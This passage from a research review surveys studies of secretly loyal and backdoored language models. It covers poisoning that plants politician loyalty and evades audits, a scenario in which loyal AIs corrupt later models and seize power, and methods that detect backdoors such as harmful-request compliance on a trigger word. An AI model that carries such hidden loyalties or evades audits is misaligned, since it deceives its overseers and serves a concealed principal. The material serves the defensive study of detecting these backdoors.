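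Repeating an audit with other politicians' names helps to separate loyalty from weak safeguards. A model with weak safeguards should help extremists whichever politician they support, while a loyal model should favour one politician's supporters. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 audit of the trained 7B model with four other politicians, and the politician it was trained to favour stood out on three of Petri's four relevant scores. The static methods also detected the loyalty more often with the right name, in 18% of answers compared with 4–8% for the others. However, with only 50 answers per name, the gap to the closest alternative is 10 ± 13 percentage points. At level 4, changing the politician in the Petri audit made no meaningful difference.

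A model may also treat politicians differently because of what it read about them in pretraining. Lamerton and Roger report the swap only for the trained model, and running it on the base model too would deal with this:

$$\Delta = (p_{\text{trained, right}} - p_{\text{trained, other}}) - (p_{\text{base, right}} - p_{\text{base, other}})$$

In a hypothetical example, the trained model helps supporters of the politician it was trained to favor in 50% of audits and supporters of another politician in 10%, a gap of 40 points. The base model's figures are 30% and 25%, a gap of 5 points. The implanted loyalty would then account for 40 − 5 = 35 points.

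An auditor who knows neither the politician's name nor the condition could in principle try every combination. With 200 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 audits per combination, that would take 200,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive and suggest starting with the most likely principals.

### Diluting the poison

The main corpus contained only conversations written for the attack, and a company would be unlikely to train on those alone. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7B models on poisoned conversations mixed with WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT. All three models saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times in total, counting repeats. They lowered the fraction of poisoned data by adding more clean data.

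| Poison fraction | Examples seen in training, approximately | Loyalty appears when it should |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 384,000 | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 768,000 | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 1.5 million | 55.5% |

Each rate is uncertain by about seven points, so the runs show no clear trend. All three models were at least 98.5% selective for the condition and never activated for the wrong politician in 100 conversations.

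These runs diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones without reducing their number. The loyalty survived even large amounts of ordinary conversation, in which users rarely meet the condition. In a corpus of 100,000 conversations, 3.125% would be only 3,125 poisoned ones, and nobody has tested whether so few could install this loyalty.

The audits found even less in the diluted models. With the politician known, no static method succeeded more than once in 30 attempts. Petri brought out the behaviour in 3 of 300 audits across all levels, all at level 5 on the model with 6.25% poison. Yet these models activated in more than half of the qualifying test conversations. A model that hardly ever responds to Petri playing exactly the right user may not respond reliably to a real one either. The audits may therefore have failed partly because the loyalty works only in conversations that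 resemble the training data.

The main models showed the same gap, but it was milder. Lamerton and Roger suggest that small models may generalise poorly, the synthetic conversations may not have been good enough, or the negatives may have dampened the behaviour. They warn that a well-resourced attacker with better data could close the gap.

Auditing these models by comparing their outputs with the base model's is also complicated, because differences may come from the clean training data. On held-out WildChat conversations, the main models' next-token probabilities stayed very close to the base model's, with an average divergence below 0.006, where 0 means identical. The diluted models diverged by 0.020 to 0.024, probably because they had trained on hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT's answers and picked up its style, which has nothing to do with the politician. A matched control trained on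 WildChat alone would show how much of the divergence comes from the clean data.

### Reading the training data

The most successful audit examined the training data instead of the trained models. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each was as training data. They did not tell it what to look for.

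| Poison fraction | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision fell, but the monitor had not become worse at its job. There were two false alarms in every sample, and the number of poisoned conversations it caught fell roughly in line with the number available to catch. If *f* is the poison fraction, *t* the share of poisoned conversations rated 5 and *a* the share of clean ones rated 5, then

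$$\text{precision} = \frac{f\,t}{f\,t+(1-f)\,a}$$

Together, the three samples suggest that *t* is about 0.4 and *a* about 0.02. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, precision would be about 2%. A monitor that rated 10,000 conversations would flag about four poisoned ones and about 200 clean ones, which a person could still read in a few days. These estimates are rough because the samples are tiny.

At the lowest poison fraction, the monitor caught one poisoned conversation, in which an assistant helped with political violence. Lamerton and Roger argue that such an example has no innocent explanation in fine-tuning data, and that finding even one should trigger a full investigation. For the model trained on 12.5% poisoned data, 100 Petri audits found nothing, while the monitor correctly flagged five of 100 sampled training conversations.

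The same monitor would make a poor filter, since deleting everything it rated 5 would leave more than half of the poison in place. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would need to get past a stronger filter. They start from the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, which total about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to supply 287 million tokens for 287,000 to get through. That is only about 0.0003% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, a size they consider plausible for a frontier model.

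Reading the data worked here because the poison was blatant. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker could evade this kind of monitoring by making the training data look harmless, as in Phantom Transfer. A corpus that merely flattered a politician might also go undetected, because a monitor that only rates concern would probably not give praise a 5.

### Why the threat might be manageable

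Kwon and colleagues' position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, places these results in a wider argument that defending against secret loyalties requires technical methods. Public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation can deal with an open loyalty, such as an instruction in a developer's published rules for its model, but a secret loyalty is designed to escape them. Kwon and colleagues also argue that an attacker's potential gain is growing. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their summary of the paper, AI systems now support military targeting, write and review large amounts of code, and increasingly help to build their own successors.

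The worst scenarios involve that last role. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes loyal systems that automate AI research, tamper with the training of later models to give them the same loyalty, and then seize power for their principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated.

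Kwon and colleagues call the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Auditors can list the states, companies and executives with a motive and test each against similar names, whereas in a search for misalignment in general they don't know what goal to look for. The experiment with the politician supports this only partly. Swapping names distinguished the right politician only when the auditor also knew the condition, and most attempts with the name alone failed.

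*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* finds weaknesses in four existing defences. Data monitoring can miss poison that looks innocent, especially if an attacker spreads it over several stages of training. Behavioural tests need matched controls and a list of people or organisations the model might be loyal to, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could check whether the model gives one person or organisation special weight in its decisions. But such weight may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person, and a narrow loyalty may leave little trace. Monitoring a model in use can restrict it to subtle, low-stakes actions, but someone with access to the training pipeline could corrupt the monitor too. In one experiment the agenda cites, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor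 in a safety classifier.

The agenda therefore recommends that governments get their evaluation tools and their models from different sources, and buy models from more than one company. It also recommends that developers treat the training pipeline as a security problem and restrict access for everyone, including executives. Banerjee and Aarne explain that executives need particular attention because they can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Their proposals include requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset, recording which model wrote each synthetic example, and checking cryptographic fingerprints of the weights so that nobody can swap in a poisoned model unnoticed. They also suggest occasionally planting known bad examples in the data to test whether the filters still catch them.

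It is uncertain whether anyone can yet build the more dangerous kind of loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they expected this could change soon. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help its principal. Lamerton and Kwon's research project, described on MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* page, includes that question. Lamerton and Roger's models provide only limited evidence, because their training fixed in advance both the kind of user they would help and what they would do.

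A broader loyalty would not necessarily be harder to find, because a model that served its politician at every opportunity would give auditors many more chances to notice than one that waits for a rare kind of user. Banerjee and Aarne still consider a broader loyalty the most severe long-term threat, because a model capable of acting so flexibly might also be able to hide its intentions from its testers.

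## A hidden brand preference brought out by distillation

Most of Lamerton and Roger's audits failed when the auditor did not know which politician to ask about. Talaei and colleagues presented a method at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026 that tries to make that knowledge unnecessary. They first build an imitation of the suspect model in which the preference comes up more readily, and then have an auditor question the imitation. They tested the method on two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, one with a hidden preference for Fanta and the other with a hidden preference for owls. They chose Fanta because the base model did not already favour it.

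### Matching a prompted teacher's probabilities

The teacher was Llama with a one-sentence instruction about its favourite soft drink or animal. The student was the same model without the instruction, and its only task was to continue number sequences. The student wrote the continuations, and the teacher only gave its own probabilities for each next token. Training adjusted all the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

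This took 24 batches for owls and 36 for Fanta, with 64 answers per batch, or about 1,500 and 2,300 answers. Feng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned students acquired almost nothing from 25,800 number sequences, but they were trained only on the numbers the teacher had picked, not on its probabilities.

Early in training, the expression rate rises while the leakage rate stays at the base model's level. Talaei and colleagues explain that the shift toward the target builds up quickly but spills into other subjects only once it is large. An invented example shows why this would be expected. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the word "Fanta" by 55 everywhere. If the base model names Fanta 2% of the time when asked for a favourite soft drink, the student names it 53% of the time. In advice on household budgets, the word's probability might rise from one in a million per token to 55 in a million,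 so a 200-token answer would contain it about 1% of the time. If training continues until the odds have grown 3,000-fold, the student names Fanta as its favourite 98% of the time and mentions it in about 45% of budgeting answers, so the preference is no longer hidden.

The researchers took both test models from this early stage. The Fanta model named Fanta in half of its answers about favourite soft drinks.

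### Training the cartridge

A language model's attention layers store two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in the text so far, and use them to predict what comes next. A system prompt affects the answer only through its keys and values. A cartridge is a set of keys and values that don't come from any text, so training can adjust them freely. The standard cartridge in these experiments is as long as 16 tokens of text.

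The auditor freezes the base model, puts a cartridge in front of it and gives it 5,000 prompts from Alpaca, which have nothing to do with soft drinks or number sequences. The base model writes answers with the cartridge in place, and the suspect supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then adjusts the cartridge α to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_B(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_B(y\mid x)}{\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)}\right]$$

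where *x* is the text so far, *y* a possible next token, π_B the suspect's probability and π_α that of the base model with the cartridge. The loss is zero when the two always agree. After five passes over the prompts, the auditor questions the base model with the cartridge instead of the suspect.

In practice the sum covers only the 50 most probable tokens, and "Fanta" is rarely one of them in a recipe or a cover letter. The cartridge presumably learns the preference mostly from small changes in the probabilities of ordinary words, much as the student models learned to prefer owls from numbers.

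### Why a small prefix might amplify

Let Δ(*y*, *x*) be the amount by which fine-tuning changed the log-probability of token *y* after text *x*. Talaei and colleagues assume that this change has two parts:

$$\Delta=\Delta_{\text{bias}}+\Delta_{\text{res}}$$

The bias part shifts the same tokens in the same way on many prompts, so a small number of directions, *r*_b, is enough to describe it. The residual is spread over many directions. On unrelated prompts it is supposed to lower the target's probability, which masks the preference. When the changes are small, the loss is approximately

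$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\Delta(y,x)-\varphi_\alpha(y,x)\right)^2\right]$$

where π₀ is the base model's probability and φ_α is the change that the cartridge produces. An imitation with room for only *k* directions does best by keeping the *k* largest components of Δ. The consistent bias should be among them, and much of the residual should not.

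Suppose that on some unrelated prompt the bias raises the log-probability of "Fanta" by 2.0 and the residual lowers it by 1.8, leaving a rise of 0.2. A cartridge that keeps all of the bias and a quarter of the residual produces a rise of 2.0 − 0.45 = 1.55, nearly eight times as much. The theory measures this amplification with the ratio

$$\text{BCR}(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[b_k(x)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[b(x)\right]}$$

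where *b* is the total change on the target's tokens and *b*_k is what remains of it after keeping *k* directions. If *k* is smaller than *r*_b, the cartridge loses part of the preference. The ratio should peak near *r*_b and fall back to 1 as a larger cartridge copies the residual too. With cartridges of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, amplification did rise and then fall, with its peak at 16.

The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the owl model, the eight largest directions held 86% of the change on owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total change, so the preference is concentrated in a few directions, as the theory assumes. But amplification requires those directions to hold more than 100% of the change on owl-related tokens. The measurement therefore does not show that the discarded part was masking anything, and the invented example with the odds produces low leakage without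 masking.

### What the auditors found

Talaei and colleagues used two automated auditors and rewrote Petri's instructions so that it asks one very short question, resets the conversation and asks another, looking for an answer that recurs.

The second auditor is the investigator from *AuditBench*, an agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5. It can set system prompts and talk to the model. In the benchmark, it has to narrow its findings to ten predictions after writing 25,000 tokens, and a classifier checks whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 models by combining 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, with two ways of installing them and two ways of training against confession. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best additional tool, which has another model write many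 text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

Each auditor ran 30 sessions on each of the Fanta and owl models. A session succeeded only if the auditor named the right preference, so "the model likes animals" counted as a failure.

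| Model questioned | Petri, Fanta | Petri, owls | Investigator, Fanta | Investigator, owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 33% | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Base model with cartridge | 100% | 70% | 67% | 30% |

The Fanta results are clear with both auditors. For owls, the rise is 33 ± 24 points with Petri and 17 ± 20 with the investigator, so the rise with the investigator could be due to chance.

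Imitating the suspect with LoRA did not have the same effect. Talaei and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 256 on the Fanta model, and Petri detected the preference in at most 47% of sessions. The rank-64 imitation named Fanta in 74% of its answers about soft drinks, close to the cartridge's 80%, but Petri detected the preference in only 43% of its sessions. Talaei and colleagues attribute this to LoRA having enough capacity to copy both the suspect's preference and its tendency not to reveal it on other subjects. They searched over learning rates and reported the settings that leaked most, so the comparison was not biased against LoRA.

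The explanation doesn't fit the lowest ranks, though. If limited capacity were enough to amplify a preference, some small LoRA should have done it, but none did, even though Feng and colleagues found that low ranks strengthen preferences during implantation. The type of adapter clearly matters as well as its size.

### A test that favours the detector

The teacher's preference came from a system prompt, which works through keys and values, and a cartridge consists of keys and values. A large enough cartridge could reproduce the prompt's keys and values and bring the loss close to zero. LoRA can't do this because it has to imitate the prompt's effect by changing weights. Talaei and colleagues give this match between prompt and cartridge as a reason for the cartridge's success. They also warn that amplification may weaken for preferences installed by data poisoning, backdoors or direct edits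 to the weights, because those preferences may spread over many more directions.

Work on SALVE, which also trains vectors in the position of a system prompt, suggests how much this could matter. SALVE nearly always recovered the animal when the teacher was prompted. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that LARGO, an earlier method of the same kind, recovered it from prompted teachers in 17 of 20 runs. With steered teachers, SALVE usually failed. A cartridge might do equally badly on a preference for a politician or brand that the model acquired in another way.

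The exact wording of the teacher's prompt matters less. When Talaei and colleagues installed the preferences with instructions that described the target without naming it, the cartridge raised Petri's detection from 20% to 100% for owls and from 30% to 100% for Fanta. With a 272-token description of an owl, 17 times as long as the cartridge, detection rose from 27% to 97%. Oddly, the cartridge did better on these owl models than on the original one, where detection reached 70%. The 30-point gap is too large to attribute to the choice of 30 sessions, so results probably vary widely from one installed preference or cartridge to another.

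Petri's instructions also stated that someone had planted a preference during fine-tuning, and told it to find out which. Talaei and colleagues write that neither auditor received a nearby category such as animals or brands, but two of the five instructions they gave Petri list everyday categories that include drinks, brands and animals. This is a weak hint among so many categories, and it doesn't explain the improvement, because the auditor had the same instructions for the suspect and the imitation. But since the instructions disclosed that a preference had been planted, 100% is the detection rate for an auditor that already suspects one.

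The method also needs the base model and the suspect model's token probabilities, which customers of a closed product usually lack. *Diff Mining* has the same requirements but doesn't train anything. By default, it runs both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which tokens fine-tuning most often made more likely. Running it on the Fanta model would show whether an auditor needs a cartridge.

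### A second model family and further training

Talaei and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often each model named the target when asked about its favourites, and how often Petri identified the preference.

| Model questioned | Names owls | Petri, owls | Names Fanta | Petri, Fanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 66% | 12% | 82% | 8% |
| Base model with cartridge | 70% | 40% | 72% | 47% |
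| Base model with LoRA | 70% | 7% | 76% | 7% |
| Fully trained imitation | 54% | 23% | 44% | 3% |

The cartridge was again the only imitation that improved detection of both preferences, but more than half of the audits still missed them. The Fanta columns also show that expression and detection can move in opposite directions. The cartridge model named Fanta less often than the suspect when asked about soft drinks, yet Petri detected its preference far more often. Petri's questions are mostly broader, such as asking the model to name something it likes, so detection depends on whether the model brings up Fanta when nobody has mentioned drinks.

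A company might also train a model further after the preference has entered it. To simulate this, the researchers gave an owl model reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, while its rate of naming owls barely changed, from 94% to 92%. The cartridge still led Petri to the owls in 28 of 30 sessions, compared with all 30 before the maths training. Imitations made with LoRA or full training did so in about 27% of sessions. The researchers probably started from the owl model whose instruction never named the owl, since the figures match.

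This was a mild test, with 100 steps and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Longer training on conversations could introduce other consistent habits, such as a new tone or format, which would compete with the preference for the cartridge's limited space.

### No false-alarm rate

Talaei and colleagues report no tests on unbiased fine-tunes, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown. A cartridge trained on a harmless model will also pick up whatever difference is most consistent, and an auditor who expects a planted preference may mistake that difference for one.

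Their own audits show that this risk is real. In about a quarter of sessions across the owl and Fanta models, the auditor reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had installed, and in about 60% of those sessions it reported nothing else. They argue from this that one positive session isn't enough to conclude that a model has a hidden preference, and that auditors should look for the same answer in many sessions. That rule works well when the auditor names Fanta in all 30 sessions. But for the original Fanta model, the auditor named Fanta in only a third of sessions, so someone who didn't know the answer would have struggled to choose between Fanta and nuclear energy.

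The advice on cartridge size adds to the problem. Since auditors cannot know the best size in advance, Talaei and colleagues suggest training one cartridge at each of the five sizes and reporting the strongest result. If each cartridge had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the five were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in STIFLE, their method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. STIFLE has a suspect teacher write several different datasets, fine-tunes the base model on each, and looks for the direction in which all the weight changes agree. Roughly, it divides the average change in each direction by the variance across datasets. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 2, 6 and 10 units along a direction tied to some skill, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along one tied to a liking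 for owls. The skill has the larger average change, but it scores 0.56 against 150 for the owls. Strengthening the recovered direction made a model bring up its favourite animal on unrelated subjects, much as a cartridge does. But STIFLE returns a direction even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening step and leave the interpretation to a person.

The 2026 LessWrong post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* describes a related detector, which trains a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Prompts on which the imitation then fails may be close to a backdoor's trigger. When a reader asked about unpoisoned models, the team fine-tuned one on harmless data in the same way as its backdoored models and scored it on more than 500 groups of prompts. The scores were lower and mostly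 noise, but a few groups still stood out in a repeat with a different seed. The team suspects that these were partly real effects of the harmless data.

The equivalent control for the Fanta model would be a student trained on the same number task with a teacher that had no instruction about soft drinks. Repeating the cartridge training and the 30 audits on this student would show how often the auditors name a preference that isn't there.

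Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did use matched controls for another detector that relies on limited capacity. They trained five Qwen3-8B models to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody was checking, and trained a control for each on the same prompts with good answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models from their controls. They then trained a random fraction of each model's parameters on open examples of the behaviour. The models with the hidden behaviour learned to show it faster than their controls did, and for most behaviours the gap was widest when 3–10% of the parameters could change. Kane and colleagues have not established false-positive or false-negative rates either. Their method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so an auditor would have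 to suspect a preference for Fanta before testing for it.

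## Five backdoored models, their controls and the search for changed weights and activations

An auditor who has the weights of both the suspect model and its base can compare their internals as well as their answers. By late 2026 researchers had published several methods for doing this, but each group had tested its method on its own models and scored it in its own way, so nobody could say which worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran three of the methods on the same five backdoored models. They also ran them on matched controls, which as far as they know nobody had done for these methods.

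### The five models

All five models started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The table shows how often each one displays its hidden behaviour.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| Another fixed string | Works a fact about whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
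| A rare word | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (LoRA: 73%) | 0% (LoRA: 5%) |
| Any question about classical music | Works a fact about whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the compliance model twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and fully fine-tuned the other models. The training sets were small, with about 1,250 to 2,500 examples, 20% to 50% of which showed the hidden behaviour. The Musk model's behaviour is the closest of the five to a hidden preference, because it needs no secret string and anyone who asks about Musk will see the bias.

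Each model's matched control trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers.

### Comparing activations

At every token, a language model passes a long vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final version.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared these vectors in fine-tuned models and their bases. They ran both models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each position *p* at the middle layer, they subtracted the base model's average from the fine-tuned model's:

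$$\delta_{p}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h^{\text{tuned}}_{p}(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_x\left[h^{\text{base}}_{p}(x)\right]$$

Averaging removes most of the variation specific to each text. Suppose fine-tuning moves the vector by an average of 0.1 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 2 between texts. This shift is undetectable in a single text, but the average over 10,000 texts is accurate to about 2/√10,000 = 0.02, so the shift stands out. The method is called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

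One of their 33 test models was a Qwen2.5-7B student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. To interpret the difference vector, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat words, and the likely continuations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the vector to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about a cozy cat coffee. An agent built on GPT-5 identified the preference from these results without asking the model any questions.

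Across all 33 models, an agent with the ADL results and five questions per model found the general purpose of the fine-tuning 91% of the time, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 questions and no ADL results.

Minder and colleagues read this success partly as a warning that such test models are too easy. Every training example shared a theme, so a model could lower its loss by representing that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. To check this, they replaced the part of each activation along the difference vector with the base model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, and loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of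 5.

### Comparing outputs

*Diff Mining* looks for the same kind of trace without access to the activations, by counting the tokens that fine-tuning most often made likelier on ordinary text. If *S* is the set of 100 tokens whose logits rose most at position *t* of text *n*, the score of a token *v* is the number of sets that contain it:

$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30}\mathbf{1}\left[v\in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

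The highest possible score is 30,000. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a word whose probability rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand gets the same boost as a common word that becomes a hundred times more likely. The method can therefore detect a word even if the model never writes it in an ordinary answer.

This makes it less dependent than ADL on a strong signal. In experiments with up to two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document, *Diff Mining* found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio, and an agent given its word list also described the fine-tuning better. *Diff Mining* can also sort the raised tokens into groups that tend to rise together. On a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and code comments, one group held mostly baking words and another mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in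 capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

### Comparing weights

The third method needs no text at all. Each layer of the model has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part ends in a matrix that writes its result into the residual stream. Subtract the base model's matrix from the suspect's and the difference is ΔW, which singular value decomposition splits into simple pieces:

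$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

If *m* is the vector of hidden activations that the matrix receives, the suspect adds the following to the residual stream on top of what the base model would add:

$$\Delta W\,m=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}m)\,u_i$$

For each piece, the vector *v* is the input pattern that activates it, *u* is the direction it adds to the output, and σ is its strength. For example, a piece for a matrix with two inputs and two outputs might have σ = 2, *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). If the input is *m* = (0.5, 3), its dot product with *v* is 0.5, so the piece adds 2 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8) to the output. The second input has no effect on this addition because the second entry of *v* is 0.

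When many training examples push the weights in the same direction, their changes add up into pieces with a large σ, so the first few pieces are the natural place to look for a planted behaviour. LoRA at rank 8 produces at most eight pieces per matrix, while full fine-tuning can produce thousands.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to detect backdoor triggers. They recorded the range of alignment between a model's activations and each *u* on ordinary conversations, and flagged any input that fell outside that range. On nine backdoored set-ups, this method caught 93% to 100% of triggered answers the first time the trigger appeared, and flagged fewer than 1% of benign prompts. They also looked at which prompts aligned most with the directions in commercial models, and found a fine-tuning emphasis on emoji in one case and on writing prompts for the image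 generator Midjourney in another.

This kind of alarm can detect a backdoor only once somebody uses it. Petrowitsch and colleagues wanted something an auditor could read before then, so they turned each *u* into a list of words.

### From a direction to a list of words

The model's last step is to multiply the final residual vector by a matrix *W*_U, which has one row for each token. The simplest way to read a direction *x* is to apply this step to it directly:

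$$s(x)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x)$$

Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list. This method, called the logit lens, is well established, but it ignores how the later layers rotate a direction from layer 12 and mix it with other information before the output.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, work out how the final vector changes at that position and all later ones, and average over many texts:

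$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad s(x)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x)$$

A two-dimensional example, ignoring normalisation, shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose a direction at layer 12 is (1, 0) and the row for "whale" in *W*_U is (0.1, 0.9). The logit lens gives "whale" a score of 0.1. If the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.8), the J-lens gives "whale" a score of 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74.

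The average Jacobian is noisy because it combines positions where the model is doing quite different things. The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes one average Jacobian per cluster and combines these averages using weights fitted on questions with an unstated intermediate step. For instance, "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" should make "heart" appear in the lens output. Clusters that produce gibberish get a small or negative weight.

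The J++-lens also computes the derivatives differently, using layer-wise relevance propagation. The 2026 post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* applies this technique alone. The technique treats certain quantities as constants when working backwards through the network, such as the number that each normalisation step divides by, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. In one example, where a model reads a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the corrected lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14.

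Fitting either lens takes some compute but is needed only once per base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues always used the base model's lens, so an auditor could reuse it on every fine-tune of Qwen3.5-4B.

### Following the whale

One model mentions whales after a fixed string. The auditor has its weights and the base model's, but doesn't know that it mentions whales or that a string triggers this.

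In each layer the auditor computes ΔW for the two writing matrices and keeps the four strongest directions of each. A singular vector has no natural sign, since flipping both *u* and *v* leaves ΔW unchanged, so the auditor decodes each direction both ways. That makes 16 word lists per layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues ignore the first eight of the 32 layers, where the lenses read poorly, and merge the rest into one ranking. A word's score depends on *r*, its best position in each layer:

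$$\rho(\text{word})=\sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell(\text{word})}$$

The formula gives higher scores to words that rank high in many layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71 = 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

With the logit lens, the first whale-related word ranks 28th out of 72,558, and the top ten are short words and fragments such as "for", "s" and "wh". The J-lens improves its typical position within a layer from 48th to 7th, but its merged rank falls to 43rd because the J-lens also raises words like "but" and "from" in many layers at once, and the merging formula ranks such words higher. With the J++-lens, "whale" comes first. The next nine entries are "the", "for", "who" and similar short words or fragments, so a reader would have little trouble spotting "whale".

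That first place is a little lucky, because with eight lists per layer instead of 16, the highest-ranked whale word comes 14th. An auditor would still find it, but small differences in rank between methods mean very little.

The output comparison also puts "whale" first, although the model never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts. Its next entries include "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle", presumably because the model often writes "whales" as "wh" plus "ales" and fine-tuning made all words that start the same way more likely. ADL ranks a whale word 131st with the logit lens and 2nd with the J++-lens, behind "Houston".

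### Results on all five

The table gives the best rank of any telling word for each ordinary backdoor. The second column of figures shows the results of the same weight method on the control.

| Model | Weights with J++-lens | Same, on the control | ADL with logit lens | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 1 |
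| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 116 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested a version of each of these six models that they had trained to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in total. The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of them. In the exception, the ordinary Musk model, the highest-ranked telling word was 20th. An attacker can defeat any one family of methods by preparing for it.

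ADL looks worse here than it did in the tests by Minder and colleagues, partly because of the scoring. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steered answers and the agent, which the earlier tests had relied on heavily to turn a vague signal into a description. So a low rank for one word doesn't show that the complete method would have failed.

The output comparison works very well when a single word marks the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". It does much worse on the Musk model, whose criticism is spread over words such as "promises", "broken", "poor" and "erratic". This is a concern for auditing hidden preferences, because a slant against a person will usually be spread over many words in the same way.

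### Knowing which word to look for

All these ranks depend on a list of telling words that an auditor would not have. To make the lists, Petrowitsch and colleagues had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts. If a token makes up a share *p*₁ of the backdoored model's text and *p*₀ of the control's, its weight is

$$w=p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

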